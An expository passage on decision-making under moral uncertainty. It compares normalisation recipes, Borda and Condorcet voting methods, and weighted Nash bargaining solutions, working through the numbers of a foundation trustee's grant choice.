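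Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli tried to turn shared judgements into a general method for comparing moral views. Sepielli's version looks for three options where both views agree on the ratio of the value gap between the first and second to the gap between the second and third. It then treats each gap as the same size on both views. MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to contradictions. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, saving one adds 9 units on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 unit on prioritarianism. Both views hold that saving the second woman adds as much as saving the first, so by Sepielli's method one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both women are 64, saving one still adds 9 units on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on prioritarianism,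 so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. Sepielli later withdrew the proposal.

Christian Tarsney suggested looking for shared kinds of reason instead. If one view values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, we should assume, other things being equal, that beauty matters to the same degree on both. This method can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose one view values a unit of pleasure as much as a unit of knowledge, a second values a unit of knowledge as much as a unit of beauty, and a third values a unit of beauty as much as two units of pleasure. If every value keeps its worth from view to view, one unit of pleasure is worth two. Tarsney answers that an agent with these credences must have some belief that explains why a value matters more on one view than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that sceptics deny that anyone needs such beliefs,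 so requiring them assumes what Tarsney set out to show.

MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale, on which each option has an amount of choiceworthiness independent of how it compares with other options. They compare it with mass. If mass consists only in relations between objects, a world in which everything is twice as heavy is no different from ours, but it is different if each object has its own quantity of mass. Similarly, two moral views could rank every option and every lottery identically while more is at stake according to one of them.

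Their example is a woman who has always thought her family's welfare more important than strangers' and comes to believe that everyone's counts equally. She might conclude that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter more. Both conclusions recommend the same acts, but some disappointment would be fitting after the first, and a new sense of connection with strangers after the second. The trustee faces the same ambiguity. View 2 might raise benefits abroad to the importance that View 1 gives to benefits in the town, or it might lower benefits in the town to the importance that View 1 gives to benefits abroad. *k* would be larger in the first case.

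On this account, "View 2" covers a family of views with the same structure but different stakes, and the trustee should divide her credence among them. Suppose she gives 0.2 to a version with the numbers as written and 0.2 to a version with numbers one tenth as large. The totals are 6 for the shelter, 7.9 for nurse training and 8.8 for the nets, the same as if *k* were 0.55. The version with larger numbers has most of the influence. This becomes a serious problem when someone has a tiny credence in a version with enormous numbers.

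The universal scale explains what it would mean for *k* to have a true value, but it is less helpful for finding that value. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the usual methods of ethics, which are intuitions about cases and theoretical argument. These can rule out a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. They are unlikely to settle whether *k* is 0.2 or 0.5, and in the trustee's case that difference changes which option wins.

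### Recipes for equal influence

Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that we treat the best available option as equally good on every view, and the worst as equally bad. Each view's numbers then run from 0 to 1:

Equal range: (CW(X) − lowest CW) ÷ (highest CW − lowest CW)

Lockhart defended this as fair competition between views. His principle gives every view the same range, just as an election counts every qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly each voter feels. In the grant case, View 1's numbers become 1, 0.7 and 0, and View 2's become 0, 0.425 and 1. The weighted totals are 0.60 for the shelter, 0.59 for nurse training and 0.40 for the nets.

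Sepielli complained that the choice of range is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Amartya Sen had made a similar objection to the corresponding rule for people's utilities. MacAskill and colleagues go further and argue that equalising ranges does not give views equal influence. Some views sort nearly all options into the permitted and the forbidden, while others have a few extreme options and many closely spaced ones in between. If we equalise the ranges over all possible options, an ordinary choice can span the full range of the first kind of view but only a small part of the range of the second.

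They give the example of a woman with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. On the utilitarian view, the best possible outcome is saving ten billion lives and the worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both views are scaled to have equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as the whole difference between those two outcomes is on the utilitarian one. She must then tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban is only one in a hundred million.

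MacAskill and colleagues prefer to scale the views so that they all have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a view's numbers from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.

Equal variance: (CW(X) − mean CW) ÷ standard deviation of CW

Subtracting the mean moves all of a view's numbers by the same amount, so we can skip it when we only want a ranking. Over the three applicants, the standard deviation is about 4.19 on View 1 and 16.39 on View 2. Dividing each view's numbers by its standard deviation gives totals of about 1.43 for the shelter, 1.42 for nurse training and 0.98 for the nets.

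One argument for equal variance is geometrical. A view that rates all options the same can never affect a decision, so we might measure a view's influence by its distance from the nearest such flat rating. With three applicants, each view is a point in three-dimensional space. View 1 is at (10, 7, 0). Its nearest flat rating gives each applicant the view's mean, 5.67, and is about 7.3 away. View 2 is at (0, 17, 40), about 28.4 from its nearest flat rating. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so scaling the views to equal variance makes their distances equal.

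The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election. If we know nothing about how an agent will divide her credence, and we raise her credence in one view very slightly, her decisions will on average improve by the standard of that view. Views have equal influence if the expected improvement is the same whichever view receives the extra credence. Measuring the improvement takes a unit for each view, and MacAskill and colleagues require it to be the same unit that the agent uses in her decisions. They report a proof by Owen Cotton-Barratt that only equal variance satisfies both requirements.

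These arguments make variance less arbitrary than range, but they depend on particular definitions of influence. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator on the project describes the search for a principled recipe as, in a certain sense, a failure.

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving each view the same number of points to distribute among the options. If the number of points is *s*, the formula is:

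Fixed sum: *s* × CW(X) ÷ (sum of CW over all the options)

This resembles cumulative voting, in which each voter may spread a fixed number of votes over the candidates. Leicht also appeals to the imaginary parliament of moral views, where a view with more points than others would in effect have extra votes for a reason unrelated to credence. With one point per view, the grant to nurse training ranks first.

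| Recipe | Implied *k* | A: night shelter | B: nurse training | C: bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.25 | **0.60** | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Equal variance | 0.26 | **1.43** | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Fixed sum | 0.30 | 0.35 | **0.37** | 0.28 |

The recipes imply very similar exchange rates, but the rates fall on either side of the point where nurse training overtakes the shelter. The margins are also so small that nurse training would win under all three recipes if View 1 gave it 7.2 instead of 7. A trustee who cannot estimate her own values that precisely should not put much weight on the shelter's lead.

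Leicht claims that a fixed sum has the advantage of still reflecting differences in stakes. He compares a world of a trillion people at 100 units of well-being each with a world of a hundred people at 101. If each view has 100 points, almost all of total utilitarianism's points go to the larger world, while average utilitarianism's points split 50.25 to 49.75 in favour of the smaller one. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on total utilitarianism, according to which far more is at stake.

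However, the fixed-sum method needs a true zero. On an interval scale, we may add 10 to all of View 2's numbers, making them 10, 27 and 50. Equal range and equal variance give the same results as before, but the fixed-sum totals become 0.40 for the shelter, 0.37 for nurse training and 0.23 for the nets, so the winner changes. Leicht allows any permissible version of the numbers for views without a true zero, which he thinks are rare. His method therefore gives no definite answer for the trustee, whose numbers have no meaningful zero.

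Leicht also has to answer an objection from MacAskill, Ord and their co-author that equal influence gives an advantage to views that strongly favour one option. If a view gives four options 97, 1, 1 and 1 points, its favourite is much more likely to win than the favourite of a view that gives them 33, 32, 32 and 3. Leicht replies that the second view moderately supports several options, and that this support still matters if cost or inconvenience later rules out the leading option. This is a fair defence when the agent wants a ranking, but less so when she has only one grant to give.

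### The options at hand or all possible options

In the grant case we rescaled over the three applicants. We could instead rescale once, over all the options that anyone could ever face, and use the resulting exchange rate in every decision. Following Sen, MacAskill and colleagues call the first approach narrow and the second broad.

A narrow recipe does not account for how much more one decision matters than another. Suppose the foundation must choose between two caterers for its annual dinner. On View 1, the local firm is better by 0.1. On View 2, the other firm is better by 40, because it would give its profits to a malaria charity. Narrow equal range rescales both gaps to 1, so the local firm wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Equal variance gives the same result. Whenever there are only two options and the views disagree, both recipes follow the view with the greater weight, as My Favourite Theory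 does.

Narrow rescaling therefore shares a defect that Gustafsson found in My Favourite Theory: it can lead an agent to follow a plan that is worse in expectation on both of the views she considers than another plan available to her. In his example, an agent will soon lean towards one of two views and then choose between a risky option and a safe one. The risky option is better by 1 on the view she leans towards and worse by 3 on the other. Narrow rescaling makes these gaps equal, so she takes the risk, although always choosing the safe option would be better in expectation on both views. She would have chosen the safe option if the exchange rate between the views had been fixed in advance at one to one.

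Narrow recipes also make the comparison between two options depend on which other options are available, so even an option nobody would choose can change the result. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator must have this dependence.

The broad approach keeps one exchange rate throughout, but the trustee would have to know the range or variance of each view over every conceivable option. A view that allows ever better worlds, such as total utilitarianism, has no highest value and therefore no range. It can still have a variance if extreme options take up a small enough part of the space of possibilities, but someone must then decide how much of that space each option takes up. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively choose the narrow approach, mainly because people can apply it. This doesn't solve the problem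 with the caterers.

### Views that only rank the options

Some views have no gaps to rescale. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking which of the two steps is larger. For such views they recommend a voting method, the Borda count. An option scores one point on a view for each option that the view ranks below it, and we multiply the points by the view's weight and add them up. (Where a view has ties, we also subtract the number of options ranked above.)

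In the grant case, the shelter scores 2 on View 1 and 0 on View 2, nurse training scores 1 on both, and the nets score 0 and 2. The weighted totals are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Nurse training scores the same on both views, so its total is 1.0 whatever the weights are. Because the views rank the applicants in opposite orders, it ties for first if the weights are equal and comes second otherwise.

With more views, the Borda count often favours a compromise. Suppose Julia, a judge, is confident that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She could convict, order a retrial or acquit. On the view she finds most likely, at 35%, convicting is best and acquitting worst. On another, at 34%, a retrial is best and convicting worst. On the third, at 31%, acquitting is best and convicting worst. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she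 should convict a man she believes is innocent. The Borda count gives 0.70 to convicting, 1.34 to a retrial and 0.96 to acquitting. A retrial seems the right result because it is first or second on every view.

Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which choose any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. These methods would also choose a retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because raising one's credence in a view can make the result worse by that view's own standard. In their example, a military commander has credence in five views and must choose among four plans, A to D. The Condorcet method they test picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which at first is plan D. The commander then hears new arguments for a view that ranks the plans C, D, B, A, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now picks plan B, which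 that view ranks below D. The Borda count never has this problem.

Other scoring systems avoid the fault too. To single out the Borda count, MacAskill and colleagues add the condition that all the options must tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option equally likely to be the better one. This condition is open to doubt, because with equal weights in the grant case it would make all three applicants tie, while someone looking for a compromise might well prefer nurse training. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference is a form of risk aversion, which they have already declined to build into the rule for numerical values.

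Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count, by giving one point per place, treats every step in a view's ranking as equally large, although the view contains no information about the size of the steps. Leicht replies that such a view also gives no reason to prefer any other spacing. This makes equal steps reasonable, but still a convention. Tarsney also objects that the count depends on how we divide up the options, and that measuring the size of each option, as MacAskill proposes, makes the result depend on features of the situation that should not matter.

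His alternative is a Condorcet method called the uncovered set. Roughly, it eliminates an option if some other option beats it head to head and does at least as well against all the rest, and it treats every remaining option as acceptable. The method selects the retrial in Julia's case and the shelter in the grant case, but sometimes it eliminates nothing. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager choosing between three job applicants who gives 30% probability to a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% to one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% to one that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three remain. The Borda count picks C, which the most likely view ranks first. But if A withdraws, the Borda count switches to B, although nothing about B or C has changed.

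Most people will have credence both in views that assign numbers to options and in views that only rank them. One could combine the numerical views first and then weigh the result against the rankings. MacAskill and colleagues found that, under this procedure, an agent's credence in a view that puts an option first can prevent her from choosing that option. Suppose she has 4/9 credence in a view that only ranks A above B above C, 2/9 in a view that gives them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a comparable view that gives them 0, 10 and 20. The two numerical views together favour C, and with a joint weight of 5/9 they outvote the ranking. If she drops the view in which she has 2/9 credence, the ranking has 4/7 of the weight and A wins.

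They very tentatively propose combining all the views in one step, by giving Borda scores the same variance as the numerical views. If View 1 only ranked the applicants, the totals would be about 1.47 for the shelter, 1.15 for nurse training and 0.98 for the nets. Nurse training would no longer be close to winning, because the Borda count puts it halfway up View 1's scale instead of seven tenths of the way. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* surveys several ways of combining views with different structures, finds serious drawbacks in all of them, and tentatively defends working in stages as the least bad.

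### When more really is at stake

Fixed rescaling rules are hardest to defend when one view plainly has more at stake. Suppose that, of the two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over animals, the broader one values an animal's life at half a human's. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both versions. Adding 800 animals leaves the value at 100 on the human-only version and raises it to 500 on the broader one. Equalizing the two versions' ranges over these two worlds and an empty one shrinks the 500 to 100, and the value of the 100 humans falls to 20. The broader version therefore loses four fifths of the weight it gave to humans, merely because it also counts animals. Equalizing variance also lowers the value of the humans, though by a different amount.

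MacAskill and colleagues make the same point with the example of a man who gradually becomes a nihilist. He first stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests do, and finally that his own happiness does. Intuitively, less is at stake for him after each step. But a method that equalises range or variance over all options would keep the total stakes constant until the last step, when they would drop to zero. His own happiness would seem to become more important each time he stopped valuing something else.

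They reply that the recipes are only for views that are not comparable. If two views are comparable, the agent should use the true exchange rate. Equal variance is for cases where no such rate exists, so there is no fact about relative stakes for it to misrepresent. This answers the objection, but the trustee must now judge whether her views are comparable before she knows which method to use. If they are, and *k* is 1, she should fund the nets. If they are not, she should use equal variance and fund the shelter.

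Leicht also defends his recipe in two other cases. Where one view seems to be a magnified version of another, he would split the magnified view into parts and give each its own credence. Where the stakes differ too much for a fixed sum to reflect, he suggests that the agent may find a view more credible for large decisions than for everyday ones. The second suggestion is hard to accept, because a credence measures how likely a view is to be true, and that does not depend on the size of the decision.

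The case for a recipe is stronger for the foundation's members because, unlike hypotheses, they can be wronged by being given little influence. Those who hold View 1 could reasonably object if they lost influence because others claimed to care more. They could also respond by exaggerating. Under equal range, if they reported nurse training as worth 1 instead of 7, the shelter's lead over its closest rival would grow from 0.01 to 0.20. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no non-dictatorial normalisation satisfying the Pareto condition is immune to lying. The Nash bargaining solution at least removes the argument about units, since multiplying any party's numbers by a positive constant doesn't change the result.

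## The Nash bargaining solution

People who disagree about how to spend shared money usually negotiate until they reach something each can accept, without first putting their values on one scale. In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral view is right could decide in a similar way, by imagining a negotiation between representatives of the views.

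### Delegates who have to agree

Bostrom proposed an early version of the moral parliament that Newberry and Ord later developed. Each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. Suppose someone gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The parliament would mostly serve her own interests, but the egoist delegates would give way on the issues that matter most to the utilitarians. Bostrom thinks she might donate part of her income to research on risks to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

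A 90% majority would normally have no reason to give way, so Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This makes even a small bloc worth bargaining with. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never acts on an option that hardly any delegate supports. Newberry and Ord use the same device, which they call proportional chances voting, and also let the delegates propose compromises. In their example, Kira, the diner choosing between pork pie and linguine with clams, could also order a lentil curry. Only 30% of her delegates think the curry is permissible, but none would strongly object to it, while most would strongly object to the pork. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry.

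The foundation's parliament would have 60 delegates for View 1 and 40 for View 2. If they all voted for their favourites, they would expect a 60% chance of the night shelter and a 40% chance of the bed nets, which is worth 6 on View 1 and 16 on View 2. Nurse training is worth 7 and 17, so every delegate has a reason to vote for it instead. But the View 2 delegates might insist on a one-in-ten chance of the nets, with nurse training otherwise. That is worth 6.3 and 19.3, which also beats 6 and 16. The parliament's rules don't determine which of these deals the delegates will make, and Bostrom calls the model a metaphor and "a bit under-determined".

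Bargaining theory supplies a rule for choosing among deals that everyone prefers to no deal. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses bargaining without the voting. Its model takes a list of moral views, the person's credence in each, the available options and all lotteries over them, and each view's scores for the options on an interval scale. Like maximising expected choiceworthiness, the model requires every view to rank lotteries by their expected value.

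The model also needs a disagreement point, the outcome from which we measure each view's gains. In a real negotiation, this is what happens if the talks fail. Moral views do not hold talks, so the person has to choose a disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several. A simple one combines each view's worst result, which in the grant case is 0 for both views. The gains are then the same as the numbers in the original table.

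Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), compares bargaining with a version of that approach that uses a rescaling procedure, and leaves open which is better.

### Nash's problem and his conditions

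In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, and asked how much each should expect to gain.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each assigns every item a number for its value to him. In Nash's solution, Bill trades everything except the box for everything of Jack's except the hat. Bill gives up items worth 8 to him for items worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up items worth 4 to him for items worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other trade has a higher product.

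If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, his gain would be 14 and Jack's would be 4. The sum of their gains would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Comparing the sums means little, because the unit for each man's numbers is arbitrary. If we divide all of Bill's numbers by three, the sum is higher when he hands over the ball. The product is higher when he hands it over, whichever units we use.

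Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and showed that only the product meets them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four:

1. Pareto optimality: no available agreement is better than the solution for one party and at least as good for the other.
2. Symmetry: if the parties' situations are exactly alike, they gain equally.
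3. Invariance to rescaling: multiplying one party's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement is the solution.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable, but the solution remains available and the disagreement point stays the same, the solution does not change.

Nash did not list the third condition separately. He took for granted that a person's utilities have no natural zero or unit, and set the zero at the outcome if the parties don't cooperate. He interpreted symmetry to mean that the parties bargain equally well.

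Nash defended the fourth condition at more length. He argued that if two people would agree that a bargain is the fair one out of a large set, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other bargains. They would then face a smaller set with the same fair bargain. Arrow has a condition of the same name, but it concerns changes in people's rankings rather than the removal of alternatives.

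### Why only the product will do

We can follow the short proof using the grant case. Nash treated the parties as equals, so both views have a weight of 0.5 for now. Of all the options and lotteries, a lottery with an 87% chance of nurse training and a 13% chance of the nets has the largest product of gains. It is worth about 6.09 on View 1 and 20 on View 2, for a product of about 122, compared with 119 for nurse training alone. No other result ties with it, because an even chance of two different results with the same product would have a higher product.

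We now divide View 1's numbers by 6.09 and View 2's by 20, which the third condition allows. On a graph with View 1's gains on the horizontal axis and View 2's on the vertical axis, the lottery moves to the point (1, 1). The shelter is at (1.64, 0), nurse training at (1.15, 0.85) and the nets at (0, 2).

No available point can have coordinates that add up to more than 2. Suppose there were one at (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*), with *a* + *b* greater than zero. Take a lottery that gives a small chance *t* of that point and otherwise stays at (1, 1). The product of its gains is

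(1 + *ta*)(1 + *tb*) = 1 + *t*(*a* + *b*) + *t*²*ab*

If *t* is small enough, the last term is too small to matter, so the product is greater than 1. This is impossible, because (1, 1) has the largest product. In the grant case, the coordinates add up to 1.64 for the shelter and exactly 2 for the other two options.

Every available point therefore lies in the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). (Nash drew a large square, but a triangle is enough here because no gain is negative.) In a different, hypothetical negotiation, every point of the triangle is available. The parties' situations are then exactly alike, so by symmetry they gain equally. By Pareto optimality the solution also lies on the sloping edge, so it must be (1, 1).

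The real negotiation has fewer possible outcomes than the triangle, but (1, 1) is still one of them, so it remains the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Converting back to the original units gives the 87/13 lottery. The same steps work for any other two-party problem in which both parties can gain.

Anyone who rejects the result must reject one of the conditions, usually independence. The proof applies a choice from the whole triangle to the foundation's decision, even though most points in the triangle aren't available to the foundation. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada, 2025) points out that independence is natural if the parties are maximising a single quantity, but that balancing efficiency against equity may not be equivalent to maximising a single quantity.

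### Giving the views unequal weights

Equal weights do not suit a trustee who has 60% credence in View 1. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced a version of the solution with unequal weights in 1972. If *d*ᵢ is the value of the disagreement point on view *i*, the weighted Nash product of option X is

NP(X) = (CW₁(X) − *d*₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(X) − *d*₂)^p₂ × … × (CWₙ(X) − *d*ₙ)^pₙ

and the rule is to choose the option or lottery with the highest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the person's credences as the exponents. Multiplying View 2's numbers by *k* multiplies every product by *k* to the power 0.4, so the ranking stays the same and the trustee needs no exchange rate.

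In the grant case, the shelter and the nets both have a product of zero, because each is the worst option on one view. Nurse training has a product of 7^0.6 × 17^0.4, or about 9.98. A small percentage change in a view's gain changes the product by about that percentage times the view's weight, so we can use this to check whether a lottery could do better.

Replacing nurse training with a lottery that gives the shelter a 1% chance raises View 1's gain from 7 to 7.03, or 0.43%, which adds 0.26% to the product after weighting by 0.6. View 2's gain falls by 1%, which takes off 0.40%, so the product is lower. If the lottery gives the nets a 1% chance instead, View 1's gain falls by 1%, which takes off 0.60%, and View 2's rises from 17 to 17.23, or 1.35%, which adds only 0.54%. Larger chances of either alternative reduce the product further, because with each step the percentage gain to one view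 shrinks and the percentage loss to the other grows. Nurse training without a lottery is therefore the Nash solution.

Repeating the calculation with other weights shows that nurse training wins whenever View 1's weight is between 0.575 and 0.7. Economists use the term "random dictator" for a lottery that picks each view's favourite with probability equal to that view's weight. When View 1's weight is 0.7, this lottery would be worth 7 on View 1, exactly as much as nurse training. When it is 0.575, the lottery would be worth 17 on View 2, again the same as nurse training. In the grant case, nurse training wins if and only if it is at least as good as the random dictator on both views, which is also the test that the foundation's imaginary delegates applied to it.

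Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, made that guarantee an axiom. They proved that the weighted Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and never leaves a party worse off than the random dictator would. Their proof resembles Nash's but uses a different triangle. For the grant case, its corners are at (0, 0), (11.67, 0) and (0, 42.5), where 11.67 is 7 divided by 0.6 and 42.5 is 17 divided by 0.4. All three applicants lie inside it or on its edge. If the whole triangle were available, the random dictator would be worth 0.6 × 11.67 = 7 on View 1 and 0.4 × 42.5 = 17 on View 2. The point (7, 17) is on the sloping edge, so every other point in the triangle is worse on at least one view, and a rule that meets the guarantee must choose (7, 17). Nurse training is at that point, so by independence the foundation funds it.

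This is a better argument for the weighted rule than an appeal to its formula, at least for the foundation's members. Those who hold View 2 can reasonably ask not to do worse than they would in a lottery weighted by the number of members who hold each view. The trustee's 40% hypothesis is not a person who can make that request, so the axiom needs a different defence in her case.

### Where the weights come from

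In economics, unequal weights usually represent unequal bargaining power, which can come from differences in patience. Suppose two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each round of delay reduces its value to both of them to a fraction δ of what it was. The first proposer then gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). This is about 53% when δ is 0.9, and it approaches one half as the delays become negligible. If one person is more patient, the division instead approaches a weighted Nash solution that favours that person, a result that Anbarci and Sun credit to Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky.

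Patience doesn't apply to moral views, so this account gives no reason to use credences as weights. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai 1977) is more helpful. It shows that the weighted solutions are exactly those that satisfy all of Nash's conditions except symmetry, and that we get them by applying the equal-weight solution to several copies of each party. With three delegates for View 1 and two for View 2, the product of the five gains for nurse training is 7³ × 17², and its fifth root is 7^0.6 × 17^0.4. So if we accept a parliament with delegates in proportion to credence, and treat the delegates as equals, the weights equal the credences.

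For the same reason, splitting a view into duplicates makes no difference. Under My Favourite Theory, the trustee changed her decision when she realised that View 1 was really two views, each with a credence of 0.3. Under Nash bargaining, the two views contribute 7^0.3 × 7^0.3 = 7^0.6 to the product for nurse training, the same as before.

A view that is indifferent between all the options causes more trouble. Suppose the trustee gives 1% credence to nihilism, on which no applicant is better than another. Nihilism's gain is then zero whatever she does, so every product is zero and the rule ranks all the options equally. Greaves, in the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, lists this as an open problem and suspects that it marks a real difference between bargaining and moral uncertainty. In a negotiation, we could exclude a party with no stake in the result. The trustee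 could likewise exclude nihilism, just as it makes no difference when she maximises expected choiceworthiness. But a view on which the shelter is better than the nets by a millionth, with the nurses in between, would still have its full 1% of influence, because units don't affect the rule's result. A view's influence would then jump from zero to its full amount as soon as it had any preference.

### With only two options, a lottery

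Suppose nurse training withdraws, leaving the shelter and the nets. If the shelter has probability *q*, View 1's gain is 10*q* and View 2's is 40(1 − *q*). The weighted product is

(10*q*)^0.6 × (40(1 − *q*))^0.4

The 10 and the 40 multiply every lottery's product by the same amount, so we can ignore them and maximise *q*^0.6 × (1 − *q*)^0.4. A small increase in *q* raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 0.6/*q* and lowers the second at a rate of 0.4/(1 − *q*). The product is highest where the two rates are equal, at *q* = 0.6. The solution is a 60% chance of the shelter and a 40% chance of the nets, the same lottery that the random dictator gives.

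If two views disagree about two options, and the disagreement point combines their worst results, the weighted Nash solution gives each view's favourite a probability equal to that view's weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this as their first general result. The probabilities are the same whether the nets are worth 40 or 40 million on View 2, so the stakes don't affect them in such a choice. For example, when choosing caterers for the foundation's dinner, the rule would give the local firm a 60% chance, although almost nothing is at stake on View 1. The narrow rescaling recipes would choose that firm for certain.

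Stakes can matter when there are more options, because the rule responds to how far apart each view places them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a case with gains of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), where the middle option wins if each view's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Neither view would gain much from replacing this compromise with its favourite option.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) objects to the use of lotteries because the rule can rank a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. But without lotteries, the rule behaves oddly. If the shelter and the nets were the only options, both products would be zero and the rule could not choose between them. If nurse training were added, it would win even if it were worth only 0.1 on each view, because it would be the only option with a product above zero. With lotteries, a 60/40 chance of the shelter or the nets easily beats such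 a poor compromise.

Lotteries also limit how far bargaining can depart from maximising expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord recommend their parliament partly because it can reach compromises that maximising a weighted average would never select, whatever the weights. Nurse training would be such a compromise if it were worth 11 on View 2 instead of 17. But a 70% chance of the shelter and a 30% chance of the nets would be worth 7 on View 1 and 12 on View 2, which is as good as nurse training on View 1 and better on View 2. Nash bargaining would therefore also rule out nurse training and select the 60/40 lottery instead.

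### Between the sum and the minimum

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition without changing which option comes first. Maximising the weighted Nash product is therefore the same as maximising

p₁ × log(gain on View 1) + p₂ × log(gain on View 2) + …

This has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, with the logarithm of each gain in place of the gain itself. Doubling a view's gain adds the same amount to its logarithm whether the gain goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20, so each further unit counts for less. In an example with equal weights from Kaczmarek and colleagues, gains of 4 and 4 have the same sum as gains of 2 and 6, but their product is 16 instead of 12.

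A ranking by weighted sum depends on each view's unit but not on its zero. A ranking by the product of gains does not depend on the units, but adding a constant to one view's gains can change it if the disagreement point stays at zero. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) state that independence of the zero characterises the sum and independence of the unit characterises the product. A trustee who uses the Nash product therefore has to argue about the disagreement point instead of the exchange rates between views.

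Both rules belong to a family that economists call power means. With gains *g*₁ and *g*₂, and a number *r* that is at most 1, the weighted power mean is

(p₁ × *g*₁^*r* + p₂ × *g*₂^*r*)^(1/*r*)

When *r* is 1, the formula gives the weighted average. It is undefined at zero, but as *r* approaches zero it approaches the weighted Nash product, because *g*^*r* is then very close to 1 + *r* log *g* and only the weighted sum of logarithms matters. As *r* falls without limit, the smallest gain counts for more and more, until the best option is the one whose smallest gain is largest, whatever the weights. This rule is called maximin.

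*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) gives the unweighted family an axiomatic basis. One of the axioms is that multiplying everybody's gains by the same factor changes nothing, which is weaker than letting each party's numbers vary separately. Only the Nash product allows that, so every other member of the family needs a common scale. If we give both views a range from 0 to 1, nurse training is at 0.7 and 0.425, and the results with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are:

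| *r* | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted average | Shelter |
| 0.5 | | Nurse training |
| 0 | Weighted Nash product | Nurse training |
| −1 | | 91.5% nurse training, 8.5% nets |
| No lower limit | Maximin | 78% nurse training, 22% nets |

Nurse training is the single best option for any *r* between about −0.2 and 0.89. So if the trustee accepts the equal-range scale and some preference for balance between the views, she could fund nurse training even while quite unsure how strong that preference should be.

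Computer scientists have used the same family to let people choose a trade-off directly. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write many candidate reward functions for allocating limited help. A reward function is a formula that defines a planning system's goal. A user might ask the system to favour both older people and people on low incomes. The system scores each candidate function on both requests, and the user decides whether to maximise the sum, the product or the minimum of the scores.

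### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed the best-known rival to Nash's solution in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. They kept three of his conditions but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives, which led to a different unique solution. It gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gains, and makes that fraction as large as it can be. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already suggested in 1957 that the best result a party could hope for might properly affect what it settles for, even if nobody expects the negotiation to end there.

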